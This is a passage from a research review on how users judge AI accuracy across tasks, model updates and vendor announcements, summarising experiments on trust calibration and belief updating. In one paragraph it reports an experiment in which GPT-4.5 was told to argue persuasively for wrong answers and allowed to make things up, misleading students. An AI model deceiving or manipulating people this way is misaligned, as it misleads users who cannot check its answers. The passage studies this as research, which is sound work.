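This looks like overgeneralizing, since the true relationship between scores on different topics was about the same for the AI and the people. However, Kelly and colleagues created that similarity by choosing language models separately for each topic to match the scores of real people. This gave the "AI system" a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses that a single model might not have. Participants who expected one AI to be about equally good at everything were wrong about this one, but they may have been closer to the truth about AI models in general. The experiment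 shows more convincingly that people were slow to give up that expectation when the scores contradicted it.

### From answers users can check to answers they cannot

When people can't check an AI's answers on one kind of task, they have more reason to judge it by its answers on another. Pareek and colleagues tested this with their images of familiar and unfamiliar shapes and animals. They compared people's agreement with the AI's label for an unfamiliar image when the AI had labeled the previous familiar image correctly and when it had labeled that image incorrectly.

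The odds of agreeing were higher after a correct label than after a mistake, by a factor of 1.62 for shapes and 1.56 for animals. Someone who agreed half the time after a mistake would agree about 62% of the time after a correct label for shapes and 61% for animals. This is evidence about reliance as well as reported trust.

Most of the AI's mistakes came in the bad middle round, so these odds combine the effect of the last familiar image with that of the AI's earlier mistakes. Participants' comments suggest both mattered. Some said they judged the AI by the image just before, and others said a run of mistakes on familiar shapes had ended their trust in its answers about unfamiliar ones.

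In this experiment, the AI's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images rose and fell together, so people could use the familiar images to judge how well it would do on the unfamiliar ones. Pareek and colleagues point out that this habit would mislead people if an AI did well on familiar material but poorly on the rest. For example, a programmer who sees that a new version writes better code could wrongly assume that its tax advice, which they can't judge, has improved too.

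### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Users' expectations also depend on how hard a task seems. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that users expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for an AI, which they call human projection. In their model, a user believes that the AI has one overall ability within a field, and that its chance of success rises with that ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. The user's estimate of difficulty is a weighted average of how hard the task is for people and how hard it is for the AI. Projection is stronger when the user puts more weight on human difficulty.

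Here is how such a user would reason. Suppose they think a new AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. They believe that a strong AI solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak AI 80% and 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results after one observation:

| What the user sees | Chance of this if strong | Chance of this if weak | New belief that the AI is strong |
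|---|---|---|---|
| It solves a hard problem | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| It solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| It fails a hard problem | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| It fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |

Users expect much more of an AI after it solves one hard problem, and very little after it fails one easy problem. They apply the new expectation to every other task in the field because they have revised their belief about the AI's overall ability. This reasoning is usually sound when judging people, but it fails when problems that are easy for people are not especially easy for the AI.

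Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school maths tests. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 got 82% of them right, and its accuracy on a question was unrelated to how many people got it wrong. That model is long out of date, but the experiment only needed an AI whose difficulties differed from people's.

In the main experiment, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly. Their average prediction of 80% was almost exactly right, but only because they overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. For each 10-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a question, they predicted a success rate 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT, whose actual success rate stayed the same. Another group predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their predictions fell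 about twice as steeply as questions got harder. This suggests that people only partly expected the AI to struggle with the questions humans find hard, or that they began with a higher opinion of its ability at maths.

Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one question and revised their prediction for another, difficult one. In the published estimates, a success on a hard question raised the prediction by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux note that the effect may also have been larger for successes because a success on a hard question seemed more relevant to the hard question everyone was predicting.

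A third experiment gave participants much longer to learn. They made 60 choices between a person and the AI, saw the result each time, and then chose one or the other for each of two sets of questions. The AI got 66% right on both sets. People got 78% right on the set that was easy for them and 23% on the hard one, so the best choice was a person for the easy set and the AI for the hard one.

When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of 59 people gave it both the hard and the easy questions, compared with 15% of 58 people when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The best choice was to give it only the hard questions, which 55% of the first group and 73% of the second did. Most people in both groups learned that the AI was worse than a person on the easy questions, but some assumed its success on the hard ones would carry over. The groups were small, so the size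 of the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that vendors who give a model a human manner may make its strengths look broader.

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They showed some of its mistakes to two groups, totaling 905 parents and expectant parents. Other parents had rated both groups' answers as equally useless, but one group's answers were easier to see as misunderstandings of the question. For instance, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to fit the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

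Unreasonable mistakes reduced belief in the accuracy of the chatbot Dewey by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw unreasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and about 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use the chatbot.

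Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake, since parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful. Dewey's overall quality was the same whichever errors people saw. But parents couldn't have known that, and the experiment doesn't show whether chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food are usually worse than those that don't. If they are, the parents' inference was reasonable, even though it misled them about Dewey.

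### Errors on easy tasks and the price people will pay

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same thing in what people would pay to use an AI. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Each person saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

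Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth to you, so a bid of 25 cents suggests the person expects the tool to succeed about half the time.

More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents. Two extra failures lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the study could easily have missed an equally large effect of difficulty.

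Some of their other results do fit with projection. People's ratings of how useful AI is fell more after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones, so their beliefs may have shifted without much change in reliance. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. The researchers found this only in an exploratory analysis, but a possible explanation is that people who follow AI already know it can fail at simple things.

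The design may also have made the pattern of failures easy to learn. The diagrams ran from simplest to most complex or the reverse, and participants saw a summary at the end. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange errors if they can tell where to expect them. Average bids can't show whether participants learned the pattern, because the new diagrams also ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for those and more for the rest, and average the same as someone who had seen the opposite. Lower bids on simple diagrams alone would mean that distrust hadn't spread to complex ones.

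### From one AI to another

Distrust can also spread beyond the system that failed. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one performed badly, people became less willing to use the others, even though they were unrelated. Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. Seeing one person behave badly had less effect on their trust in other people.

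A new version has much more in common with the old one than two unrelated algorithms have with each other. A customer who gave up on the old version after bad tax advice may therefore expect little from the new one at first, whatever the vendor has improved. Those low expectations would be reasonable if the vendor has reported progress only on coding, but not if it has published good evidence of progress on tax.

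People generalise from an AI's performance on one task to some tasks more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux mention work by Vafa and colleagues in which people drew conclusions about an AI's ability in physics from its ability in maths, but not about its ability in literature. News that a model has improved at coding may likewise affect users' expectations for data analysis more than for legal advice.

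### From experience to announcements

All these experiments varied what people saw an AI do. None tested whether telling people that an AI had improved at one kind of task changed their trust in it on another, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of a vendor's claims.

A vendor's claim may raise users' expectations on a wider range of tasks than their own experience with the model does. A vendor that calls its model the most intelligent yet is describing a general ability, so readers don't have to infer one from particular tasks. Release posts also feature successes on very hard problems, the kind of evidence that raised expectations most in Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment. And they show few of the failures that users run into when they try a model themselves.

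Users know that the vendor wants to sell the model and may discount its claims. They may also see little connection between a named benchmark and their own work. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, even a figure for the exact task had only a modest effect on how often people followed the model. A figure for a different task seems unlikely to have a larger effect.

If an announced gain carried over to other tasks at the rate Biswas and colleagues report, the user in the earlier example would react much less than the one who added all 12 points to both beliefs. A 12-point gain in coding would raise the expected accuracy on tax by 3.6 points, from 70% to 73.6%. The user would still reject the tax answers, because accepting them is worthwhile only at 80%. A 42-point gain, like GPT-6 Astra's on one science benchmark, would add about 12 points and lead the user to accept them all. But the rate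 is much lower when each person is compared only with themselves. At that rate, the 42-point gain would add less than 2 points, and the user would still reject the tax answers.

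## Can users tell from their own use whether the new version is better?

A user who doubts a vendor's claims can try the new version and judge for themselves. To do that well, they have to separate differences between the models from differences between the questions they happened to ask. People seem to be bad at this, even when one model is much better than the other.

### Two unlabelled models

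Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, imitated a silent update with two of Microsoft's face-recognition models, one from 2017 and one from 2021. They recruited 252 people online and gave each eight searches. In each search, participants saw a portrait from the American Civil War and a ranked list of similar faces, and looked for other photos of the same person. A model chosen at random produced the list, and participants weren't told which one.

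On the 20 portraits in the experiment, the newer model found an average of 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the older one. It also made far fewer wrong suggestions, returning about 20 faces per search while the older model returned 378.

From the second search on, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, which is about chance. They noticed 56.98% of the changes, but when the model had stayed the same, they correctly said so only 38.38% of the time.

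In a study by Mohanty and colleagues, people said "different" 61.62% of the time when the model was the same, slightly more often than when it had changed. The researchers conclude that people were better at identifying a change than at noticing that nothing had changed, but people tended to see a change whether or not there was one. Users' complaints that a live product has got worse may therefore not mean that it has changed.

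The portrait usually changed from one search to the next, and some portraits are much harder to match than others, so participants may have mistaken a harder photo for a different model. One participant thought a new model had begun to consider ethnic features, although the model had not changed. The screen also showed how many results each search returned and how long it took, but neither significantly affected participants' ability to tell the models apart. Mohanty and colleagues report that participants relied mainly on how accurate each search had seemed, although they describe the direction of this link inconsistently.

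Yet participants rated the newer model as more accurate, giving it an average of 33.62 on a scale from -100 to 100, compared with 18.32 for the older model. Both findings can be true because ratings varied widely from search to search. The published test result implies a standard deviation of about 56 points. If you picked one search with each model at random, the newer model would have the higher rating only about 58% of the time. The difference shows up in the average over 2,016 searches, but one person can easily miss it in eight.

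Participants' own results improved less than the model did. They identified 62.64% of the correct matches in the newer model's lists and 56.05% of those in the older model's, which Mohanty and colleagues call a minimal improvement. However, these percentages cover only matches that appeared in the lists, so they leave out the newer model's main advantage. For four of the 20 portraits, the newer model found a correct match where the older model found none.

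People also spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the newer model. Merely believing that the model had changed had almost no effect on what they did, except that they scrolled through about two more results.

### A website that offered both models

The second part of the study was closer to an announced upgrade. Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old photographs, added the newer model in April 2023 and let users switch between it and the older one. Ten active users spent two weeks comparing the models on ten photos each. They knew which model was new, but not what was supposed to have improved.

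Seven of the ten users preferred the newer model. Over the 100 photos, users chose the newer model for 54, the older one for 27, and both for 19. Those who preferred the newer model often liked its short lists of close matches. One user who preferred the older model enjoyed hunting through hundreds of faces, and also thought the older model was "quite a bit more accurate". Either model could do better on a single photo. Another user found that the older model had ranked a matching face second and the newer one had missed it.

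The users also formed theories about how the models worked, and many of these conflicted. Some thought the newer model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought it looked at the hairstyle first. Two suspected the older model paid attention to soldiers' caps. One came to believe the newer model could read writing on the photos. Some felt the older model was slower. Both took the same time to return results, but the older one gave users more faces to look through.

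Since everyone knew which model was new, the label may explain some of the preference. Mohanty and colleagues suggest testing this by presenting a worse model as an improvement. One user had a better method than just comparing results, which was to try photos they already knew showed the same person from different angles and in different conditions. The newer model almost always matched them.

### How many answers it takes

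Even a user who knows every right answer needs a lot of them to detect a modest improvement. Suppose version 1 gets 90% of answers right and version 2 gets 93%. The number of answers to check from each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size. Both are common standards in research. For accuracies of 90% and 93%, the numerator is about 1.22 and the denominator is 0.0009, so n is about 1,350 answers per version, or 2,700 in total.

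Someone who checked 20 answers every working day would need more than 13 weeks with each version to tell reliably which was better. GPT-6 Astra had a successor sooner than that, after 75 days. A user who checked only 100 answers from each version would have nearly a one-in-five chance of seeing more errors from the better one.

The number depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

| Old and new accuracy | Example | Answers to check per version |
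|---|---|---|
| 22.4% and 64.6% | GPT-6 Astra's gain on Terminal-Bench Science | About 20 |
| 80% and 92% | The coding jobs in the earlier example | About 130 |
| 90% and 95% | An upgrade that halves the errors | About 430 |
| 90% and 93% | The upgrade described above | About 1,350 |
| 59.9% and 60.3% | GPT-6 Astra's gain on LifeSciBench | About 235,000 |

Users can reasonably switch versions on weaker evidence than a researcher would need. If the two versions cost the same, it makes sense to pick whichever has done better so far. But on most tasks, a few days' use can reveal only a large improvement.

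Giving both versions the same questions helps because neither can then benefit from easier ones. Suppose version 2 corrects version 1's answer on 4% of questions and gets wrong 1% that version 1 got right. The gain is still three points, but the user now needs only about 430 questions to detect it. However, they have to ask both versions every question, which few people would do with their ordinary work.

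### Judging an update by its explanations

When accuracy is hard to see, people may judge an update by something more visible. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested this by changing an AI's explanations but not its answers. In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. In two others, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. For each case, the AI made a prediction and highlighted the two facts that influenced it most, such as the borrower's income and credit score.

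After 15 cases, the researchers told everyone that the AI was updating, made them wait, and then showed them 15 more. Everyone in the same experiment saw the same predictions. For some, the AI kept highlighting the facts the old version would have highlighted, while for others one or both facts were usually different. Nobody learned whether the predictions were right.

Participants noticed the new explanations, especially if they had understood how the old AI worked. The change had no reliable effect on trust with mushrooms, which few people know much about, but with loans the effect depended on whether the new explanations made more sense than the old ones.

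In one loan experiment, the old AI highlighted facts most people consider irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, and the new one highlighted facts like income. When the explanations changed almost completely, trust rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than when they stayed the same. In the other experiment, the explanations changed from sensible to odd, and trust fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation on the same comparison. Both estimates are only just compatible with no effect. The effects were clearer, at about half a standard deviation, among people who had correctly answered all three questions about the old AI.

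None of this reliably changed how often people accepted the AI's predictions. Wang and Yin measured acceptance as the share of final answers that matched the AI's. That includes cases where the participant had agreed with the AI from the start, so the measure could easily miss a small change in reliance.

Among participants who had understood the old AI, those who saw a bigger change in the explanations also tended to think the AI's accuracy had risen more. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect any update to be an improvement and judge how big it is by how much visibly changed. But both ratings came from the same questionnaire, and someone who tends to agree with statements would have agreed with both. Every participant also knew about the update, so we can't tell whether an unannounced update would have had the same effect.

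Most chatbots don't highlight the facts behind an answer in this way, but their answers have other visible features. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 review, cites research in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. A new version that writes more smoothly and cites more sources could therefore seem more accurate on tasks where it hasn't improved.

### When users never learn the right answer

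Users can count an AI's errors only if they can recognise them. But they often ask about things they don't know, and find out much later or never whether the answer was right.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people judge an AI when they get little feedback on its performance. They asked 301 people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with an AI's help. The first 20 cases were ones where people usually feel sure of their answers. The AI was right on 70% of these cases in every group, but its answer matched the one most people would give on 40%, 70% or all of them, depending on the group. Everyone then saw the same AI predictions on ten harder cases.

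People whom the AI had agreed with most often switched to its predictions on the harder cases more than those it had agreed with least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought the AI was more accurate. The switching pattern was similar whether the AI was right or wrong. People had no information about the AI's record, so they judged it by how often it agreed with them.

Judging a new version by whether it agrees with answers you feel sure about is reasonable if those answers are nearly always right, but otherwise it can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a user is right on 80% of the questions they feel sure about. If version 1 always agrees with them on those questions, it is also right 80% of the time. If version 2 is always right, it disagrees with them on a fifth of those questions, so it looks worse to them.

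An accuracy figure can correct this. Before starting the harder cases, the 466 people in Lu and Yin's second experiment learned that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of the earlier ones. The figure affected how often they followed the AI, and their earlier agreement with it no longer had a significant effect. But this figure described cases the participants had just worked through, unlike a vendor's benchmark score.

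In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In both groups, it agreed with each student twice and disagreed twice, so students couldn't tell whether it was right from how often it agreed with them.

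In an experiment with 128 students who never learned the right answers, the accuracy of the AI's earlier advice made no difference to its influence. On the fifth question, which students felt unsure about, the AI's advice changed the minds of 90% of those who had earlier received correct advice and 89% of those who had received incorrect advice.

At the end of a larger experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer to a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who talked with the AI and got no feedback, it persuaded 38% of those it had previously advised well and 48% of those it had misled, not a significant difference. Its record did matter among students who saw the right answer after every conversation.

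The students could recognise bad advice to some extent. Even without feedback, they rated the misleading AI as wrong more often, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. In their first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the AI was also more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But they did not rely on the misleading AI less at the end.

Jones and colleagues told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and let it make things up, so its errors may have been harder to spot than a commercial chatbot's ordinary mistakes. But an AI that is always right and one that is always wrong differ far more than any two successive versions do.

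Experiments with simpler automated aids are closer to an upgrade, because the aid improves while people are using it. In a study by Rittenberg and colleagues, an aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, but participants received no direct feedback on its performance, and their trust fell throughout. Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab suggests that people may have decided early on that the aid wasn't worth considering and never noticed that it had improved.

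Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used a similar design but also measured reliance. The 80 people in their analysis judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, when the true ratio was 51 to 49. They answered, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. For half, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, and for the rest it fell by the same steps.

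Trust did not change significantly in either group. But when people disagreed with the aid, those with the improving aid became slightly more likely to adopt its answer, and those with the worsening aid slightly less likely. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust. Reliance could also have changed without anyone learning anything about the aid. When the aid is right only half the time, many disagreements are over images the person judged correctly, but once it is always right, every disagreement is over an image the person got wrong. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers and more willing to change them, so they would adopt the aid's answer more often even if they hadn't noticed that it had improved.

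### Do people check less when errors are rarer?

Users find errors only if they look for them, and a more accurate AI gives them less reason to look. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives the accuracy of checked work as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the chance that the AI is wrong and q is the chance that the person catches the error. Checking adds p × q to accuracy. If people catch half of the errors, checking adds five percentage points when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only half a point when it is wrong 1% of the time. The paper extends a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon to show that if an employer pays only for accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

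People checking answers for their own use face a similar calculation. In the earlier tax example, a wrong answer took an hour to fix. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of the errors. Each check saves an average of three minutes of fixing if the AI is 90% accurate, 2.1 minutes at 93%, and 1.5 minutes at 95%. Checking is worthwhile at 93% but not at 95%, so a user who stops checking after a real improvement may be choosing sensibly.

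Users can only decide what to check based on how accurate they expect the AI to be. If an announcement persuades someone that a 90% accurate version is 95% accurate, they will skip checks that would have saved them a minute each. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines theoretically how misjudging an AI's ability affects workers' effort.

People may also become worse at checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors are especially likely to miss things that rarely occur, and argues that verifying a very accurate AI could therefore take more effort than verifying a less accurate one.

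Users' own accounts partly fit these predictions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described checking an AI's work less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when they were confident in the AI. Some did so deliberately, but others realised only later that they had. One said that finding a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. In the last survey, 74% of the 23 participants used AI for difficult problems, more than for simple or complex ones. But their confidence that they could prove an answer correct declined on the difficult and complex problems. The samples were small, and the study had no comparison group. Neither this survey nor the accounts in *Looks Fine to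 Me* compared how much people checked before and after an AI became more accurate, so the idea that people check less after an upgrade is still a prediction.

If users check fewer of the new version's answers, it will look better than it is. Suppose version 1 makes 10 errors in every 100 answers, and a user who checks half of the answers finds five. Version 2 makes seven errors, but the user now checks only a quarter of the answers and finds fewer than two. Errors have fallen by 30%, but the errors the user sees have fallen by about 65%.

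## How quickly do visible errors correct an inflated expectation?

Some errors are hard to miss, such as code that fails to run or a cited article that doesn't exist. If an announcement has made someone expect too much of a new version, and they then see whether each of its answers is right, theories of trust in automation predict that their trust will fall to the level the AI deserves. But the theories don't specify how long this takes, as *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) notes in a discussion of automated driving. Some experiments suggest that people learn too slowly, while others suggest that a handful of errors can put people off an AI that performs better than they do.

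### An ideal learner

To judge whether people learn too slowly, researchers need a standard for how fast they ought to learn. Biswas and colleagues used the Beta-Bernoulli model, a textbook formula for estimating how often something succeeds:

new belief = (S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Here p is the accuracy the user expected at the start, c is the number of right answers they have seen since, and f is the number of wrong ones. S is the weight of the starting expectation, counted in answers. A user with an S of 10 who expects 90% accuracy holds that expectation as firmly as if they had already seen nine right answers and one wrong one. One more wrong answer would lower it to 9 out of 11, or 82%, while one more right answer would raise it to 10 out of 11, or 91%.

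Suppose, as an illustration, that an announcement leads a user to expect 90% accuracy with an S of 10, and the AI's true accuracy on their tasks is 60%. After n answers, ideal learners expect, on average, 60% plus 300 ÷ (10 + n) percentage points. The average overestimate is 30 points at the start, 15 after ten answers and 5 after 50. Individual expectations also vary by luck, and after 50 answers about two thirds of ideal learners would expect between 59% and 71%.

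If the user takes only half of the ideal step from their current belief each time, the first wrong answer lowers their belief from 90% to 86% instead of 82%. This user needs about 360 answers to come within 5 points, more than seven times as many as a user who takes full steps. Halving the steps slows the correction so much because the formula gives each new answer less influence than the one before, so a user who underreacts to the first few answers can't easily catch up later.

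The number of answers also depends on how firmly the user held the expectation:

| Weight of the starting belief (S) | Ideal belief after one wrong answer | Answers needed with ideal steps | Answers needed with half steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 25 | About 180 |
| 10 | 82% | 50 | About 360 |
| 20 | 86% | 100 | About 710 |
| 100 | 89% | 500 | About 3,500 |

An announcement can raise both p and S. A score from a test with thousands of questions may make users very confident in their expectation, which is justified for tasks like those in the test. If they are equally confident about a different kind of task, they may need hundreds of disappointing answers to change their minds.

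A user can start making better decisions long before their belief about the AI's accuracy is correct. In the earlier tax example, accepting the AI's answers was worthwhile only if its accuracy was above 80%. With an S of 10, the ideal learner's belief drops below 80% after six answers on average, and the half-step user's after 13. At two tax questions a week, that takes the ideal learner three weeks and the half-step user six and a half. Getting within 5 points of the true accuracy would take the ideal learner 25 weeks and the half-step user about three and a half years. Both are much longer than the 75 days that GPT-6 Astra was the newest Astra.

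All of this assumes that the user sees every error. If an AI is 60% accurate but the user notices only half of its errors, it looks 80% accurate, and their belief settles near 80% however long they use it.

### How far people move after each answer

Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues restated their belief about the AI after every answer. Before each task, they also said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. The researchers used these replies to work out each person's S. Someone who expects 90% and says they would drop to 82% after an error has an S of about 10.

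People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as their own replies implied they would under the formula. The estimate was 0.52 using only participants' own replies, and between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers filled in missing or inconsistent replies in different ways.

The figure of 360 answers may not apply to real users, because Biswas and colleagues compared each person's movements with the steps on an ideal learner's path, which drifts away from the person's own. Someone who always moved half as far as the ideal learner would stop halfway to the truth. In the illustration, they would settle at 75% and never come within 5 points of the truth. After ten answers, the length of each task in the experiment, that person would be at about 82.5% and the half-step user at about 81%, so the experiment was too short to distinguish the two patterns, even though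 they lead to very different final expectations.

The analysis also removed each person's average movement within a task. The figure of one half therefore mainly reflects how differently people reacted to right and wrong answers, and is a weaker measure of how far they had moved by the end.

In *The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed their data and found that 67.3% of the belief reports did not change after feedback, and 76.4% changed by less than five points. Among the reports that did change, the change was 0.949 of the ideal, with a 95% range from 0.83 to 1.08. The average of about one half therefore combines many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed by about the right amount.

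The figure of 0.949 for the reports that moved does not show that people learn perfectly whenever they learn at all. Some participants may have waited for several answers before they moved the slider. Their reports would then show several small steps as one large one, which would inflate the figure. Biswas and colleagues treat 0.949 as a description of the data, not as a measure of how fast people learn.

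A person's belief can also change without changing their report. Suppose an ideal learner expects 90%, has an S of 10 and rounds every report to the nearest ten. One right answer raises the belief to 91%, and the report stays at 90%. After nine right answers in a row, the belief is almost 95%, but the report is still 90%. If the first answer is wrong instead, the belief falls to 82% and the report to 80%. An ideal learner could therefore leave most of their reports unchanged. Other people may not bother to move a slider for a small change.

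The data partly fit this account. People changed their reports more often when the outcome was further from what they expected, and slightly more often after wrong answers than after equally surprising right ones. They changed about 37% of reports in each of the first three rounds of a task and about 29% to 33% in each later round, as one would expect if they gave each answer less weight than the last.

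Rounding is a much better explanation when a participant's report doesn't change after one answer than when it doesn't change for a whole experiment. Some participants never changed their report within any of the three tasks, although the AI's results were as far from their expectations as from everyone else's. Their average error was 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else's fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

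That is a reduction of about 31% over ten answers. In the illustration, ten answers reduce the half-step user's average error by 29% and the ideal learner's by half. The comparison is loose, because some participants held their beliefs more firmly than others, and some expected too little of the AI instead of too much. Still, half steps seem to describe the participants who changed their expectations reasonably well, at least during the study.

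Nobody in this experiment had read a vendor's claim. A belief based on a release post may be easier to correct, because users know the vendor is trying to sell the product, or harder, because the post includes test results.

### Three hundred answers without a change in trust

A longer experiment found no correction. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people much the same orange-or-blue task as Holland and colleagues, but told them the true answer every time. Over six blocks of 50 images, the automated aid's accuracy again rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. After every ten images, participants rated how far they agreed that they could trust the aid.

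Feedback did not bring trust into line with the aid's accuracy in either group. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with the useless one, even though by the end their aid was no better than chance. In the study by Rittenberg and colleagues, which gave no direct feedback, trust fell even as the aid improved. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback kept trust steady in their study.

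The Beta-Bernoulli formula depends on the number of right and wrong answers, not their order. In both groups the aid was right on 225 of the 300 images, so an ideal learner who assumed that its accuracy was constant would finish with the same belief in either group. Someone who suspected that its accuracy was changing would give more weight to recent answers and finish with more trust in the improving aid. Participants instead finished with less trust in the improving aid than in the other one.

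Even so, people may have known more than their ratings show. "I can trust the automated system" expresses a general judgment, which may be harder to shift than an estimate of whether the next answer will be right. Participants got more images right when the aid was more accurate, so many of them were evidently still following it, but Holland and Neyedli did not measure how often. The link between the aid's accuracy and the participants' was stronger in the group that started with the perfect aid, which fits the researchers' suggestion that an early good record made people less critical later.

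This aid changed by ten points at a time, and sudden failures might be easier to notice in a new model version, which usually changes all at once. But the result is still a warning for any user whose first weeks with a version go well, perhaps because they began with the tasks it does best.

### Leaving an algorithm after seeing it err

Experiments on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgment to a more accurate formula, seem to suggest the opposite. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with final samples of 206 to 1,036 people. In the first, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. They could use a statistical model, which the researchers described as sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts".

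Before making predictions for money, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Others saw 15 of their own, both sets, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten paid rounds. They earned a dollar for each of those forecasts within five percentiles of the true result.

Across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who had not, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters. This was true even of people who had seen it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

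Logg (2019) points out that the paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, though others often cite it as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general. That focus makes it more relevant to announcements. Participants who had seen no forecasts knew only a flattering description of the model, much like a customer who has read a release post but not yet tried the product.

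Although participants were wrong to prefer a worse forecaster, some loss of confidence may have been justified. Nobody can forecast a student's career precisely, so 15 forecasts would have shown them many misses that the description hadn't prepared them for.

The choice was also all or nothing. If someone thinks the model is slightly better than they are, a small drop in confidence is enough to make them abandon it for all ten rounds. A person's beliefs can therefore change slowly while their reliance changes suddenly, as in the tax example.

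Chatbot users can usually edit the output, which may soften their reaction to errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use imperfect algorithms "if they can (even slightly) modify them". A programmer who finds a bug in generated code, for example, can fix that line and keep the rest.

People can react more strongly to failures than to successes without overreacting. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (2026) summarises three patterns that Yang and colleagues identified: trust at one moment depends on trust just before, failures lower it more than successes raise it, and it stabilises with repeated use. An ideal learner shows all three. At an expected accuracy of 90%, a wrong answer shifts the formula's estimate nine times as much as a right one, because the user already expected a right answer. To show that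 people overreact, an experiment has to find a larger gap between their reactions to failures and successes than an ideal learner would show.

### Confidently wrong answers

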